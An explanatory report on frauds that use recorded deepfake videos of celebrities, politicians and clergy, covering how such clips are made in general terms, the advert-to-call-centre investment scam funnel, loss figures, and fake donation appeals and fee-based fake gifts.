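# Recorded deepfake endorsements by celebrities and charity figures in fraud

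## What recorded fake endorsements are and how they are made

A recorded fake endorsement is a finished synthetic or altered video in which a real public figure appears to back an offer or appeal that they never backed. The figure may seem to recommend an investment, sell a pill, announce a prize or ask for donations. Fraudsters pay to show these videos as adverts, or post them on social media, and take money from viewers who believe them.

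*Investment scams surge*, an article by Lipson for the British consumer group Which?, describes a fake endorsement that a retired woman in Yorkshire, whom it calls Kate, saw on Instagram in 2026. The video looked like an episode of *Question Time*, the BBC's political debate programme. In it, Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform UK party, appeared to accuse Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, of not telling the public that they could earn millions by investing. Bailey stormed off while the audience cheered and clapped, and Farage gave out a phone number. Kate rang it because she thought she had to act quickly on something already "in the public domain". She lost £200, and her bank stopped payments of £17,000 more. She later learned that Farage had not been on the programme for over a year.

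Adverts with much the same plot, but more violent, spread on X that June. GB News' *Nigel Farage addresses 'bizarre AI videos'* describes footage in which police officers pull the two men apart, and adds that Bailey has never appeared on *Question Time*. The posts led to a web page for a trading scheme that would supposedly turn £250 into £1 million in 11 weeks, according to Cyber Daily's *Bank of England warns of AI-deepfake scams featuring Nigel Farage* (2026).

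The definition covers only videos finished before anyone sees them, so the person on screen cannot respond to the viewer, unlike a fraudster who wears a false face on a live call. The public figure must be real, which excludes videos of invented company directors. They must also have had no part in the offer. This excludes an influencer who promotes a terrible investment under their own name, because the endorsement is genuine even though the product is bad.

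The terms "deepfake" and "celeb-bait" are both broader than "recorded fake endorsement". A deepfake is any AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, so the term also covers pornography and political hoaxes made this way. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses "celeb-bait" for scam adverts that use a public figure's image to attract clicks, even if the image is only a stolen photograph.

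### What the videos ask for

In most documented cases, the fraudsters ask for an investment, usually in cryptocurrency or through a trading website. *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* (Cavaglieri, 2025) describes a former police officer from Belfast who saw a Facebook advert in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, discussed investment bonds with the broadcaster Piers Morgan. Later that day she saw Martin Lewis, Britain's best-known consumer finance journalist, apparently promoting the same bonds. She took both videos for news stories and left her contact details. The second must have looked like independent confirmation of the first. Kate made a similar mistake when she thought she was watching a television debate, which people view with less suspicion than an advert.

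Other videos sell products. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used in Celebrity Perfume Scam Mislead Consumers* records that fake clips of the British influencer Molly-Mae Hague recommended a perfume in July 2025. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026), citing the Brazilian regulator's account, reports that a Brazilian operation used deepfakes of the model Gisele Bündchen to sell a nonexistent anti-wrinkle kit and took more than R$20 million before the police made arrests. Health products are a large part of this trade. ConsumerAffairs, an American consumer news site, described a fake in which Bill Gates promotes a "cure" for Alzheimer's disease.

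In a fake giveaway, the prize is advertised as free and the fraudsters make their money from a side charge. Which?'s *The celebrity ad scams you're most likely to see* describes a fake Taylor Swift video that announced a giveaway of Le Creuset cookware. Viewers filled in a survey that asked for personal information, then paid a shipping fee for a prize that never existed. The fraudsters got both the fee and the payment details. AARP's *Deepfakes and AI Scams*, a warning from the American organisation for older people, says that if you have to send money to claim a "free" prize, it is a scam.

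A fake donation appeal is probably harder to discover than the other forms because the donor is not waiting for a parcel or trying to withdraw a profit.

### Whose faces fraudsters use

The UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), takes reports of scam adverts from the public and sends alerts to the platforms that carry them. The ASA's *A year in scams* records 2,589 reports in 2025, which led to 169 alerts. That year's scam adverts used the faces of Starmer, Farage, Elon Musk, the BBC presenter Naga Munchetty and the television doctor Hilary Jones, among others. Most of the celebrity adverts promoted cryptocurrency and other investments, and some promoted products such as weight-loss supplements. The ASA also sent more than 20 alerts about adverts inside mobile games. Many of these adverts were for weight-loss pills, and their landing pages often mentioned Jones.

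Fraudsters tend to choose a person who suits the offer, such as a doctor for a pill or a finance journalist for a savings scheme. Musk suits cryptocurrency because he has publicly supported it, and Which? adds that his unorthodox habits make it hard to tell a false statement attributed to him from a true one.

Only ten of the 169 alerts concerned deepfake videos, all for cryptocurrency scams. This may understate how common such videos are, because the ASA counts only paid adverts that somebody suspected and reported, and people fooled by a video do not suspect it until later. The ASA also found that many more of the adverts and websites used AI in some form, such as fake news footage or portraits of company owners who do not exist.

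Other counts suggest that the ten are a small sample. Cavaglieri and colleagues at Which? found eight deepfake cryptocurrency videos on YouTube in one month of autumn 2025. She also cites the media research firm Fenimore Harper, which reported in 2024 that rogue advertisers had spent £21,000 in one month on more than 250 adverts about Starmer on Meta's platforms, reaching up to 891,834 people. Fenimore Harper's count covers fake adverts generally, so some may not have contained video.

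### Four ways of making a clip

Fraudsters have four basic methods, which differ in what they need to start from and in how much of the result is real.

| Method | Source material | What remains genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned voice over real footage | A sample of the person's speech; any footage of them | The whole picture |
| Lip-sync | Footage with the person's face in view; a new soundtrack | The setting, clothes, gestures and most of the face |
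| Face swap | Many images of the person's face; video of somebody else | The body, movements and room, all belonging to the other person |
| Scene generated whole | A written description or one image | Nothing, or at most the starting image |

Voice cloning uses a model that has learned from recordings of one person and can read any script in that person's voice. A few seconds of speech are sometimes enough, according to Rijo. The simplest fake adds the cloned voice to real footage without changing the picture. The speaker's mouth does not match the words, so the method works best when the lips are out of view.

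Lip-sync removes that mismatch. Software takes real footage and redraws the mouth in each frame to fit the new soundtrack. The rest of the picture is real, including any studio or suit a viewer recognises. The fact-checking charity Full Fact traced a political fake, in which Farage seemed to criticise London's leadership, back to the original video. Full Fact's *Video of Nigel Farage altered to include fake audio* notes that the original was sharper than the fake, particularly around the mouth, where poor lip-syncing leaves a haze. This example doesn't show how often current fakes still have such flaws.

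A face swap starts from a video of somebody else, often a performer who acts out the script. The older technique uses an autoencoder, a neural network with two stages. An encoder compresses each image of a face into a short list of numbers that describe pose and expression but leave out identity. Two decoders learn to rebuild faces from these numbers, one for the performer and one for the celebrity. To make the swap, the software feeds the performer's numbers to the celebrity's decoder, which draws the celebrity's face with the performer's expression. Repeating this for every frame produces a video of the celebrity doing what the performer did. The swap changes only the picture, so the maker still needs an impressionist or a cloned voice.

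The newest method needs no footage. It usually relies on a diffusion model. Developers train the model by adding random noise to images until only static remains, then teaching it to reverse the process. To generate a new image, the model starts from static and removes noise step by step, guided by a written description or a photograph of the person. Video models do this for a run of frames together so that only the parts of the scene that should move do.

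Adverts do not come with a record of how they were made, and a single advert can mix methods. Sometimes the content narrows down the possibilities. Bailey had never been on *Question Time*, so there was no real footage of him arguing with Farage on the programme to alter. The makers had to generate the scene or assemble it from separate pieces.

All four methods work best on people who are often on camera. Politicians and presenters have hours of clear speech and well-lit footage from many angles in public, so a fraudster can choose the clip that needs the least alteration. This advantage is shrinking, because a method that needs only one photograph or a few seconds of sound will work on almost anybody. But public figures also have an audience, which private people lack. Millions of viewers know Martin Lewis's face and voice and trust his advice on money, yet hardly any of them know him well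 enough to ring him and ask. Viewers are also used to seeing him talk to strangers through a screen, which would seem less natural for most people.

### From photographs to video

ConsumerAffairs describes how fraudsters moved from manipulated photographs of famous people and invented quotations to AI-generated video. The development of the technology helps date this shift.

Ian Goodfellow's team introduced the generative adversarial network in 2014. One network generates images, a second classifies images as real or generated, and both improve as they are trained against each other. The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user of that name set up a forum for pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. In 2018, the comedian Jordan Peele voiced a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. According to Rijo, it took about 56 hours to process, and a consumer graphics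 card now produces comparable video in minutes.

Rijo dates the emergence of deepfake advertising fraud as a recognised problem for platforms to 2023, when journalists were tracking fake videos of Musk and others promoting investment platforms that did not exist. Google changed its rules on public-figure impersonation in March 2024, and Microsoft changed its advertising policies that October. About five years passed between the first widely seen deepfakes and their regular use in scam adverts, probably because deepfakes first had to become faster to make. A fraudster who expects to lose an advert within days cannot spend 56 hours of processing on each one.

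Fraudsters still use photographs as well as video. In 2022 and 2023, the celebrity scam adverts that the public most often reported to Action Fraud, then the UK's fraud reporting service, showed Martin Lewis's face. Which? describes these adverts as using photographs "and even fake videos". Still images remained common in the ASA's cases from 2025. A still picture beside an invented news story costs almost nothing to produce, and it evidently continues to work.

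### How much money people lose

No official figure isolates recorded fake endorsements. The published totals are for wider categories, and some of them are very much wider.

In the UK, 34,673 people reported investment fraud in 2025, 31 per cent more than the year before, with losses of £879.8 million, according to the City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud. These figures cover all investment fraud, including fake bonds and bogus trading platforms that no celebrity appeared to recommend. The police name deepfake endorsements among the methods that victims describe but do not count them separately. The banks' total, which also covers every kind of investment scam, is far lower at £221.5 million, though still a record. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) warns that victims can take years to realise what has happened, so some of the losses in the 2025 total began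 with adverts from well before 2025.

According to its brochure, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud of all kinds in 2025. That year it also counted complaints that mentioned AI for the first time, and found more than 22,000, with losses above $893 million. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) puts the investment part of that sum at over $632 million, which would be about 7 per cent of all investment losses. The AI count covers more than deepfakes. The FBI's report, as ASIS International quotes it, describes fake celebrity videos but also fraudsters who use AI to write thousands of different chat messages. The count also misses cases where victims never suspected AI and so did not mention it.

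Only partial figures exist for losses to celebrity impersonation alone. Scams that used Martin Lewis's name took more than £20 million in two years, according to an analysis of Action Fraud data by MoneySavingExpert, the website he founded (reported in MoneyWeek's *Millions lost in celebrity ad scams*). That sum includes losses to adverts with only a photograph or a name. In Western Australia, one victim lost over A$10 million to a scam with fake celebrity endorsements. That is about a third of the state's total losses to investment scams since the start of 2024, which Consumer Protection WA's *Celebrity fakes and crypto cons drive $30m loss to investment scams* (2025) puts at just over A$30 million.

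## From the advert to the payment

An advert with a fake investment endorsement usually leads to a form that collects the viewer's phone number. A fraudster then rings that number and obtains the money. The former police officer from Belfast, whom Cavaglieri calls Karen, went through each stage in 2025 and lost £2,350.

### The advert, the news page and the form

Karen was 61 and unable to work because of ill health when she saw the fake videos of Starmer, Morgan and Lewis that February. Adverts of this kind usually imitate news. Ramsey describes one in *Deepfake warning* that ran on Facebook and Instagram. It opens as a BBC News report about a new investment initiative, then cuts to a clip of Elon Musk promoting Quantum AI, a scheme that can supposedly turn anyone into a millionaire within three to four months. The video matters most at this stage because it has to stop people scrolling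 past and give them a reason to take seriously an offer that would look ridiculous from a stranger.

A click usually opens a page made to look like a newspaper's or broadcaster's site. In July 2025, Which? researchers searching Facebook took only minutes to find adverts that led to a fake BBC story, with a transcript and video of a *This Morning* interview in which Lewis seemed to urge the public to invest in "Ashvale Cryptics". The video serves as evidence for the article because readers can apparently watch the interview for themselves. The security company Bitdefender has also found adverts whose link previews show the address of a genuine news site, which may reassure even readers who check the address.

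The page ends in a form that asks for a name, an email address and a phone number. Karen, who thought she had been watching the news, filled it in. The form doesn't ask for money, so a person who is only half convinced can complete it and put off deciding whether to pay. Once the fraudsters have the number, they can call the person instead of relying on the video.

### The adviser and the first deposit

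Within days, two "bond traders" rang Karen. They were polite and knowledgeable, and they offered to manage cryptocurrency for her. They said the money would be tied up for about a week, after which she could withdraw any profit before deciding whether to invest again. She invested the equivalent of $250 with each of them by credit card.

Files that an anonymous source leaked from two groups of call centres show the same stage from the caller's side. Journalists published their findings in March 2025 as "Scam Empire". Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that helped analyse the files, reports in *The Milking* that an agent rang each person who signed up within a day, and often within minutes during working hours. The agent asked about age, job and salary to gauge what the person could afford. One agent quickly dropped a 21-year-old, presumably because there was little money to take. Anyone who continued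 had to upload an identity document and a utility bill, as they would for a real broker, and then pay $250.

By this point, only the impression made by the endorsement remains. An agent's note about a 63-year-old Canadian records that he "was impressed with Elon Musk platform" and would invest more if it worked. Agents often gave a different company name from the one in the advert. This confused people, but many of them paid anyway. They evidently remembered that somebody famous had recommended something similar, and did not insist that the details match.

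### The invented profits and the refused withdrawal

The video plays no further part after the first payment. A more experienced agent takes over, usually the next day, and may stay in touch with the victim for months. The European Press Prize's *Scam empire* reprints the main story by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. It follows Annika Gustafson, a retired journalist in northern Sweden who needed money for dental work. On their first call, her adviser told her that her $250 had already earned $19. He later persuaded her to put $2,500 into a "risk free" Tesla deal, and three days afterwards her screen showed a profit of about $2,700. Nobody had bought any shares, and Tesla's price was falling at the time.

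The fraudsters control the trading platform's software, so they can make it show any balance. Victims see charts, market prices and a rising total. Agents sometimes let a victim withdraw a small amount to build confidence, and OCCRP found that some of these payouts came from other victims.

Larger withdrawals fail. When Annika asked for the €74,000 she thought she had made, she received an official-looking notice that the transaction had raised suspicions of money laundering and that she must pay more to release the money. Fraudsters told other victims that they owed unexpected taxes or commission charges. Qurium found that victims recovered only 2 per cent of the money they had deposited. Some later took a call from a supposed regulator or lawyer who offered to recover the rest for a fee.

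Karen met the same obstacle much sooner. The traders told her she had to invest a little more before she could withdraw even her own money. They had talked her through opening accounts with cryptocurrency services and installing AnyDesk, which lets another person see and control a device remotely, so they knew £2,000 was all she had, and they asked for all of it. One of them heard her sob, told her she was just emotional and promised to help. She sent the money, although her bank, Halifax, had warned her about scams. She contacted the bank and the police only when the fraudsters urged her to take out a loan. Halifax refunded £350 of card payments but at first refused to cover the £2,000 because she had transferred it to an account in her own name. It paid after Which? took up the case.

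### The Quantum AI campaigns

The advert in Ramsey's article belongs to a much larger set. In 2024, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the websites behind such videos for *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web*. The team began with pages that its own deepfake detector had flagged. Many of the Quantum AI videos on these pages were hosted on a single web domain, so the team searched for every other page that loaded videos from it and found dozens more scam pages. It then used the wording of those pages and the names of the video files to find others.

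By June 2024 Unit 42 had found hundreds of domains, and the number active at one time had grown from 7 in July 2023 to 175. The average domain stayed up for 142 days, which is long for a scam site, and received about 114,000 visits. The visit figure is a rough estimate based on logs of the lookups that computers make to find a website's server, and it is not a count of people. Unit 42 thinks the true number of visits is much higher.

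Most of the Quantum AI videos showed Musk. A few used the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, the former Singaporean prime minister Lee Hsien Loong or Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam. The makers had usually altered real footage by lip-sync. The same hosting domains also held videos for other schemes, in languages including French, Italian, Turkish, Czech and Russian, and each campaign typically aimed at one country. A campaign aimed at Italy showed the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, promoting a state investment programme, and one aimed at Mexico showed Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then president, promoting a similar one. In another, a fake Kazakh newsreader announced payments from the national oil company.

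Unit 42 believes that a single group probably ran many of these campaigns, because they shared hosting, techniques and instructions to the viewer. However, *Deceptive affiliate marketing*, a set of research slides, reproduces a listing for "QuantumAI English" that offered marketers a $600 commission. If several marketers could take up the same offer, one supplier may have provided the shared videos while more than one gang made the phone calls.

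### What the call-centre records add

The leaked records show that the call centres left the advertising to outside firms, known as affiliate marketers, and paid them for each person who signed up and made a deposit. The usual payment was roughly $1,000, according to Qurium (2025), and about $1,350 for a Swedish or Canadian victim. A call centre that pays $1,000 for somebody who deposits $250 starts at a loss, which helps explain why the agents push so hard for a second payment. OCCRP found no evidence that the marketing firms knew they were supplying fraudsters, but Qurium argues that they did know.

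The two groups of call centres took at least $275 million. One, based in Georgia, received $35.3 million from more than 6,179 people between May 2022 and February 2025. The larger group had offices in Israel and several European countries. OCCRP's main story puts its takings at $240 million from over 26,000 people between January 2021 and December 2024, while Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ* gives more than $247 million from nearly 27,000. Cavaglieri, in *Scam Empire*, counts 32,934 victims across both groups, which makes the average loss a little over $8,000. The first $250 is about 3 per cent of that.

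These totals include everyone who paid in, and several clients of a few brands that held South African licences told reporters they did not consider themselves victims. But of the 182 people from the records whom the journalists contacted, 166 said they had been scammed, with confirmed losses above $21 million.

The leak covers only part of the industry. *Behind the scam* (Peigné, Dragojlo and McNamara, 2025) describes another suspected network, run from Serbia, that took €250 million from an estimated 70,000 people.

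Widely reported losses in Sweden come from a different kind of fraud and should not be added to these sums. Sveriges Radio's *Small savers defrauded out of half a billion* (2025) reports that at least 5,000 small savers lost half a billion kronor, about $52 million, to "pump and dump" schemes that year. Fraudsters buy cheap shares, persuade others to buy so that the price rises, and sell before it collapses. The shares are real, so the fraudsters don't need a fake trading platform. The AI Incident Database's *Günter Mårder* describes fabricated videos and profiles of two Swedish finance figures, the investor Mårder and the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist. It is unclear how many of the 5,000 savers saw a video and how many saw only a fake profile.

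### Why a known face helps

Martin Lewis thinks the fraudsters rely on "shortcut psychological messages". He told Stocks, Mannering and colleagues (2025), in *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans*, that his own face stands for a trusted source on money and Musk's for enormous wealth. A viewer who already has an opinion of the person can rely on it instead of judging the offer, which is much harder. Most victims in the leaked records had never traded online and had little else by which to judge the offer.

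A celebrity's endorsement can persuade people to invest even when the celebrity is trusted for something other than money. Ben Fogle is a British television presenter known for rowing the Atlantic and climbing Everest. A franchise manager in his thirties, whom the journalists call Mark, watched a video in which Fogle appeared to trade cryptocurrency, and decided to risk £250. He had hoped to turn an inheritance into a deposit on a house. He lost £27,000 within a month, according to The Guardian's *Deepfakes, cash and crypto* (2025). Stocks and colleagues give a figure of at least £25,000.

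Recognition may also make a fake look more genuine. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026), a small study in which people judged real and altered clips, lists an "authenticity bias toward recognizable faces" among the reasons for their mistakes. Participants were more willing to reject a clip when they could not recognise the person in it. This bias helps fraudsters only if the audience knows the face, so they choose one for each market. Journalists who analysed 800,000 leaked adverts for OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel* found that British readers might see Musk while French readers saw the footballer Kylian Mbappé.

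Advertising systems can narrow the audience further. Fogle believes that the fraudsters targeted people who followed him on social media. His evidence is mostly that his legal team could not find the adverts, while his friends and relatives kept seeing them. His mother, who does not use Facebook, was also taken in. Advertising systems also tend to show similar adverts to people who have shown interest, which makes repetition likely. People generally find a repeated claim more believable, and Karen came across hers twice in one day, from three well-known people.

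### How much the video adds

All of this applies to photographs of celebrities as well as videos. The advert Annika saw was a fake news story about a Swedish television host who had found a way to earn money in her sleep. She suspected a hoax, but was persuaded when she noticed that a journalist at *Aftonbladet*, a national newspaper, had supposedly checked the claim. One of the promotions in the leaked files is also a fake article, in which the actor Sandra Oh signs up the talk-show host Stephen Colbert to a trading platform on live television.

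The steps that follow the advert are older than deepfake advertising. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* described them in March 2020: victims saw a Facebook advert, filled in a form, were shown fake profits and were then refused a withdrawal. The fraud already worked when the adverts used still pictures, which video later replaced or supplemented.

The Guardian reports that victims of the Georgian call centres often said they went ahead because of the deepfakes. This is good evidence that the videos persuaded them, but it cannot show whether the videos brought in more people than a photograph and a headline would have.

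The leak contains one measured conversion rate. Qurium found that 7 per cent of the people who signed up went on to make a deposit. The figure does not separate people who had watched a video from those who had seen a still advert. It also cannot show a video's main effect, which should come earlier, on whether a person clicks and fills in the form. Nobody has published the rates for those two steps.

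Among people who reported investment scams to Which? in 2025, 56 per cent of those reached online or through social media lost money, compared with 20 per cent of those reached by telephone. The gap may partly reflect the fact that people who answer an advert have already shown interest, unlike people who pick up a cold call.

OCCRP's *Scam Empire Investigation Spurs Official Probe in Georgia* (2025) reports that one of the two operations paid marketers more than $10.3 million in the first seven months of 2023 and at least $7.3 million in the same months of 2024. Unit 42 saw the number of deepfake sites multiply over roughly the same period. If video greatly increased the response to adverts, payments to marketers might have risen as it spread. The fall is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the records are incomplete and an operation can shrink for many reasons.

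The closest experiment comes from the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian financial regulator. For the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, researchers gave more than 2,000 Canadians an imaginary $10,000 to divide among six offers in a simulated social media feed. The offers included legitimate investments, conventional scams and scams enhanced with generative AI. Participants put 22 per cent more into the enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. The researchers measured the effect of AI enhancement as a whole, not of video alone. A simulated browser warning cut the share that went to scams by 17 percentage points, or 31 per cent, which implies that people without the warning put more than half of their funds into scams. They would probably have been more careful with their own savings.

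No published study appears to isolate the effect of the video. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same celebrity and the same offer, using a photograph for one group and a video for the other, and counting how many people in each group left a phone number.

Video is so cheap that its popularity among fraudsters is also weak evidence of how well it works. Unit 42 found that criminals typically charge between $60 and $500 to make a deepfake. A marketer who earns $1,000 for each depositor can recover even the highest price from one extra victim, so video would be worth buying even if it raised the response only slightly. Marketers already track which campaigns bring in depositors, and some have probably compared the two formats, but they have an obvious reason to keep the results to themselves.

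## Fake donation appeals and fake gifts from philanthropists

Fraudsters use charity in two ways. In a fake donation appeal, a celebrity, a charity leader or a member of the clergy appears to ask viewers for money. In a fake gift, a philanthropist or foundation appears to offer a large sum, but the victim must first pay a small fee to receive it. This is a form of advance-fee fraud, and the promised money does not exist.

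News reports sometimes confuse fake appeals with fake gifts. Bang Premier's *Keep alert* (2025) says that a fraudster used the actress Helen Mirren's name to ask for vast sums of money. But in the warning the article quotes, Mirren describes messages from a false charity that offered a fake gift of a large sum, and she does not mention a video.

The distinction between fake appeals and fake gifts matters because donors have some money to spare and expect nothing back, while people who apply for a gift often need money badly and will notice when none comes.

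### Appeals for donations

In November 2025, Mike Schmitz, a Catholic priest in Minnesota with more than 1.2 million YouTube subscribers, showed them several fake videos of himself. WIRED's *AI Deepfakes Are Impersonating Pastors to Try to Scam Their Congregations* (2026) describes one in which a fake Schmitz stands in front of an hourglass and warns that the "spots for sending prayers" are running out. The fake Schmitz says that the next trip is four months away and that viewers must click a link to secure their blessing. WIRED does not report what the fraudsters charged or whether anybody paid.

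WIRED found more than 20 TikTok accounts posing as Schmitz, who has no verified account there. Three of the accounts he had warned about were still active, and WIRED could not immediately tell whether their videos were fakes or clips from his real channels. Real clips would also help a fraudster, because they make an account look genuine. TikTok removed the accounts after WIRED pointed them out.

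Clergy are useful for fraudsters to impersonate partly because many of them do raise money online. AARP's *Clergy Scams* gives the example of an American church that regularly collects gift cards for food baskets, so its members might not find it odd if their minister seemed to ask for some. This fraud is older than the videos, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, issued a national alert about fake pastors, rabbis and imams in 2019. According to Zeale, a Catholic news site, many of the current fakes start as a sermon or reflection and then ask for donations or personal information. By then the viewer has been listening to a familiar preacher for some time and has less reason to question who is speaking.

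The best evidence that a fake pastor obtained money is a Florida case reported in the Miami Herald's *Scamming the faithful*. A man named Sergio watched a fake video of Jennifer LeClaire, a pastor with nearly 600,000 YouTube followers, that addressed him by name, and the fraudster later asked him for money. Sergio then contacted the real LeClaire to demand the phone call and prophetic counselling he believed she had promised him. She could not convince him that the woman in the video was somebody else, and she never found out how much he had paid.

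### Gifts that require a fee

In 2024 the Spanish newspaper El País followed dozens of TikTok profiles that impersonated Princess Leonor, the heir to the Spanish throne. The AI Incident Database dates the first of them to July that year. El País' *I thought I was talking to Leonor* (2024) describes videos, some of them AI-generated, in which Leonor appeared to offer financial help and ask viewers to say in the comments why they needed it. The comments gave the fraudsters a list of people in difficulty and led TikTok's algorithm to show the videos more widely. Some passed a million views.

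The fraudsters then sent private messages to people who had commented, asked for their phone numbers and rang them. A woman posed as Leonor and a man as her lawyer. They promised sums that sometimes exceeded $100,000, but the recipient first had to send €100 to €200 by Western Union for "taxes" or a deposit. All the phone numbers and payment accounts that El País found were in the Dominican Republic.

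Juana Cobo, a 39-year-old mother of two in Guatemala, received a TikTok message saying she had won $100,000. She paid a "tax" of about €245, then a lawyer's fee, then further sums to correct a supposed misunderstanding. In total she lost about €880, close to twice the country's minimum monthly wage, and she had borrowed the money from a relative. El País does not say whether she had seen any of the videos, so her case does not show whether the deepfakes contributed to her loss.

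El País found that the fraudsters behind the fake Princess Leonor accounts typically targeted older Latin Americans in vulnerable situations, and some profiles offered help only to people over 60. Investment fraud requires victims with savings, but a fake gift appeals most to people who have none. The fee is the scheme's weak point, because it makes little sense to charge a poor person for help. Al Bawaba's *Woman pays $800 for fake Princess Leonor account* mentions one target, Carlos Aguilar, who backed out when the fraudsters asked him for a $400 "processing fee".

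Better figures are available for a case in Indonesia, although the scammer there impersonated the president, Prabowo Subianto, rather than a philanthropist. The Indonesian National Police's *Deep Fake Scammers with Profit of IDR 65 Million Arrested* (2025) reports the arrest of a 25-year-old man who had posted fake videos on Instagram in which Prabowo and the finance minister appeared to offer government aid to people in need. Anyone who called the number in the video had to pay an "administration fee". The man admitted to making Rp 65 million, about $4,000, from around 100 people in 20 provinces, or roughly $40 each.

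He searched Instagram for "prabowo give away", downloaded other people's fakes and added captions and phone numbers. Anyone who copies a finished deepfake can make money from it without the technical skill or expense of making one. This may be why arrests had little visible effect. *Victims swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, found at least 22 TikTok accounts promoting the same scheme. Dozens of the videos, including one with 7.5 million views, were still circulating after the police had acted.

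A fake gift is more believable if the supposed giver is known for giving. Fortune (2023) describes a deepfake of the YouTuber Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, announcing the world's largest iPhone giveaway. Donaldson is famous for extravagant gifts and once helped 1,000 blind people to see, so the offer may have seemed normal to some of his fans.

### How disasters and deadlines discourage checking

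After a disaster, people need food and shelter at once, and a donor who waits a week to check an appeal may feel she has left survivors without help. Real charities make appeals as urgent as the fake ones, and some of these charities are small or new, so an unfamiliar name is less suspicious than usual. Checking a charity register or finding the official donation page takes only minutes, but a viewer who has just watched an upsetting video may click the link below it instead.

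Brian Long, whose company Adaptive Security trains businesses to recognise deepfakes, told the Californian television station KSBY that fraudsters focus on hurricane season and on people close to the damage. Long has a commercial interest in this threat because his company sells training against it. KSBY describes fake videos in which the American football player Patrick Mahomes or the singer Dolly Parton seems to help after a disaster. Its report names no victim, and the only fake it examines closely is a still image of Parton. KSBY notes that people also publish such images just for views and advertising revenue.

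Evidence about donation fraud in general is firmer. For *Pirates of Charity* (2024), Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues searched five social media platforms for donation-related terms between March and May 2024 and collected about 152,000 accounts. They used a language model to remove accounts unrelated to donations, then kept the 832 whose links, email addresses or phone numbers had been flagged by security tools. They did not check whether any of these accounts used deepfakes.

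The largest group of posts by topic asked for urgent support, often before a deadline, and came from 185 accounts. Appeals for disaster victims came from 87. Fraudsters evidently don't need a real emergency, because they can invent a deadline, as the makers of the Schmitz video did with their hourglass. They can also use a holiday as the deadline. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Fraudulent Fundraising Scams in Russia* (2026) lists Russian news reports that warned of deepfakes shortly before Defender of the Fatherland Day, a public holiday in February.

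### Why a donor may never find out

Donors give money to help people they will probably never meet, so they don't discover the fraud through a missing parcel or a refused withdrawal, as victims of shopping and investment scams can. They expect a thank-you at most, which a fraudster can easily send. Acharya and colleagues saw scammers in YouTube comments thank people who had already donated and ask others to give.

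Sergio complained because he was still waiting for the phone call he had been promised. If the fake LeClaire had asked only for a gift to her church, he would have had nothing to wait for, and the real LeClaire might not have heard about him. Angelus News reports that Rafael Capó, a Catholic priest in Miami with a large Instagram following, learned that other people were using his identity only when followers began to ask whether he had really posted certain messages or requested money.

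People also have less reason to investigate what happened to a small donation. Acharya and colleagues found 37 active fundraising pages linked to the suspicious accounts, on which 3,696 people had given $252,620. That is about $68 each, less than a hundredth of the average loss in the leaked call-centre records.

The researchers also gave PayPal 1,898 email addresses connected with the accounts. PayPal matched 1,513 of them to its customers and had at some point restricted 26 per cent of those. The other 74 per cent may include many undetected frauds, but they may also include honest fundraisers, since a warning from a security tool does not prove fraud. The same doubt applies to the $252,620.

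A donor may never have a reason to discover that an appeal was fake, whereas an investor who wants the money back will eventually discover the fraud. Investment fraud can still stay hidden for years while the victim watches an invented balance grow. No study appears to have measured how long donors take to discover a fake appeal, so it is unclear whether these appeals usually stay hidden longer.

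Fake donation appeals take longer to discover, but they also give the fraudster less leverage over the victim. An investment scammer can use the first deposit to demand a second, much larger one, as Karen's and Annika's advisers did. A donor has no profits to release and no balance to protect, so the fraudster can only ask for another gift or find more donors.

### Warnings and confirmed losses

Most published reports of fake appeals are warnings. WIRED mentions several by pastors in Alabama, New York and Florida, but these cover private messages and phone calls as well as deepfakes. The Vatican's communications office says it receives "dozens" of reports a day about fake accounts, which increasingly use AI to make the Pope appear to say things he never said. Angelus News, which reports this, does not say how many of the accounts ask for money. In Spain, fraudsters cloned an archbishop's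 voice and phoned people to ask for donations to false religious campaigns, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Voice Deepfake Used to Scam Parishioners in Mérida-Badajoz* (2025). None of these reports confirms how much anyone lost to a recorded donation appeal.

Fake gifts are only slightly better documented. The Indonesian suspect's takings and Cobo's payments total about $5,000. The Jakarta Post reports another victim, a 56-year-old woman who paid Rp 200,000 (about $12) after seeing a deepfake of a prominent businessman.

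These sums are tiny compared with the losses to fake investments. Charity scams may be rarer or less profitable, but they may also be underreported, because some victims never discover the fraud and those who do often stay silent. Cobo did not go to the police because she thought it pointless if the fraudsters were in another country. Mirren, who once sent money to claim a fake prize, has said that people are too mortified to tell anyone. Researchers could measure losses without relying on victims' reports by counting the money that fundraising pages receive, as Acharya and colleagues did, but nobody seems to have done so for deepfake appeals.

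### Harm to real charities

Some of the money that people give to false appeals would otherwise have gone to real charities, but the amount is unknown. Charity Excellence's *AI Deepfake Video and Images*, a guide for British charities, puts more emphasis on trust, which charities need to raise money and to persuade people to use their services. Steven Umbrello, who studies the ethics of technology, told Angelus News that doubt often remains after a correction. Both are predictions, and neither is supported by a measured fall in donations.

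The damage to individual relationships is easier to see. Sergio believed LeClaire herself had broken a promise, and he threatened to call the police. Capó had to answer hundreds of messages from followers who had come across fake profiles. Some had received requests to fund a ministry that did not exist.

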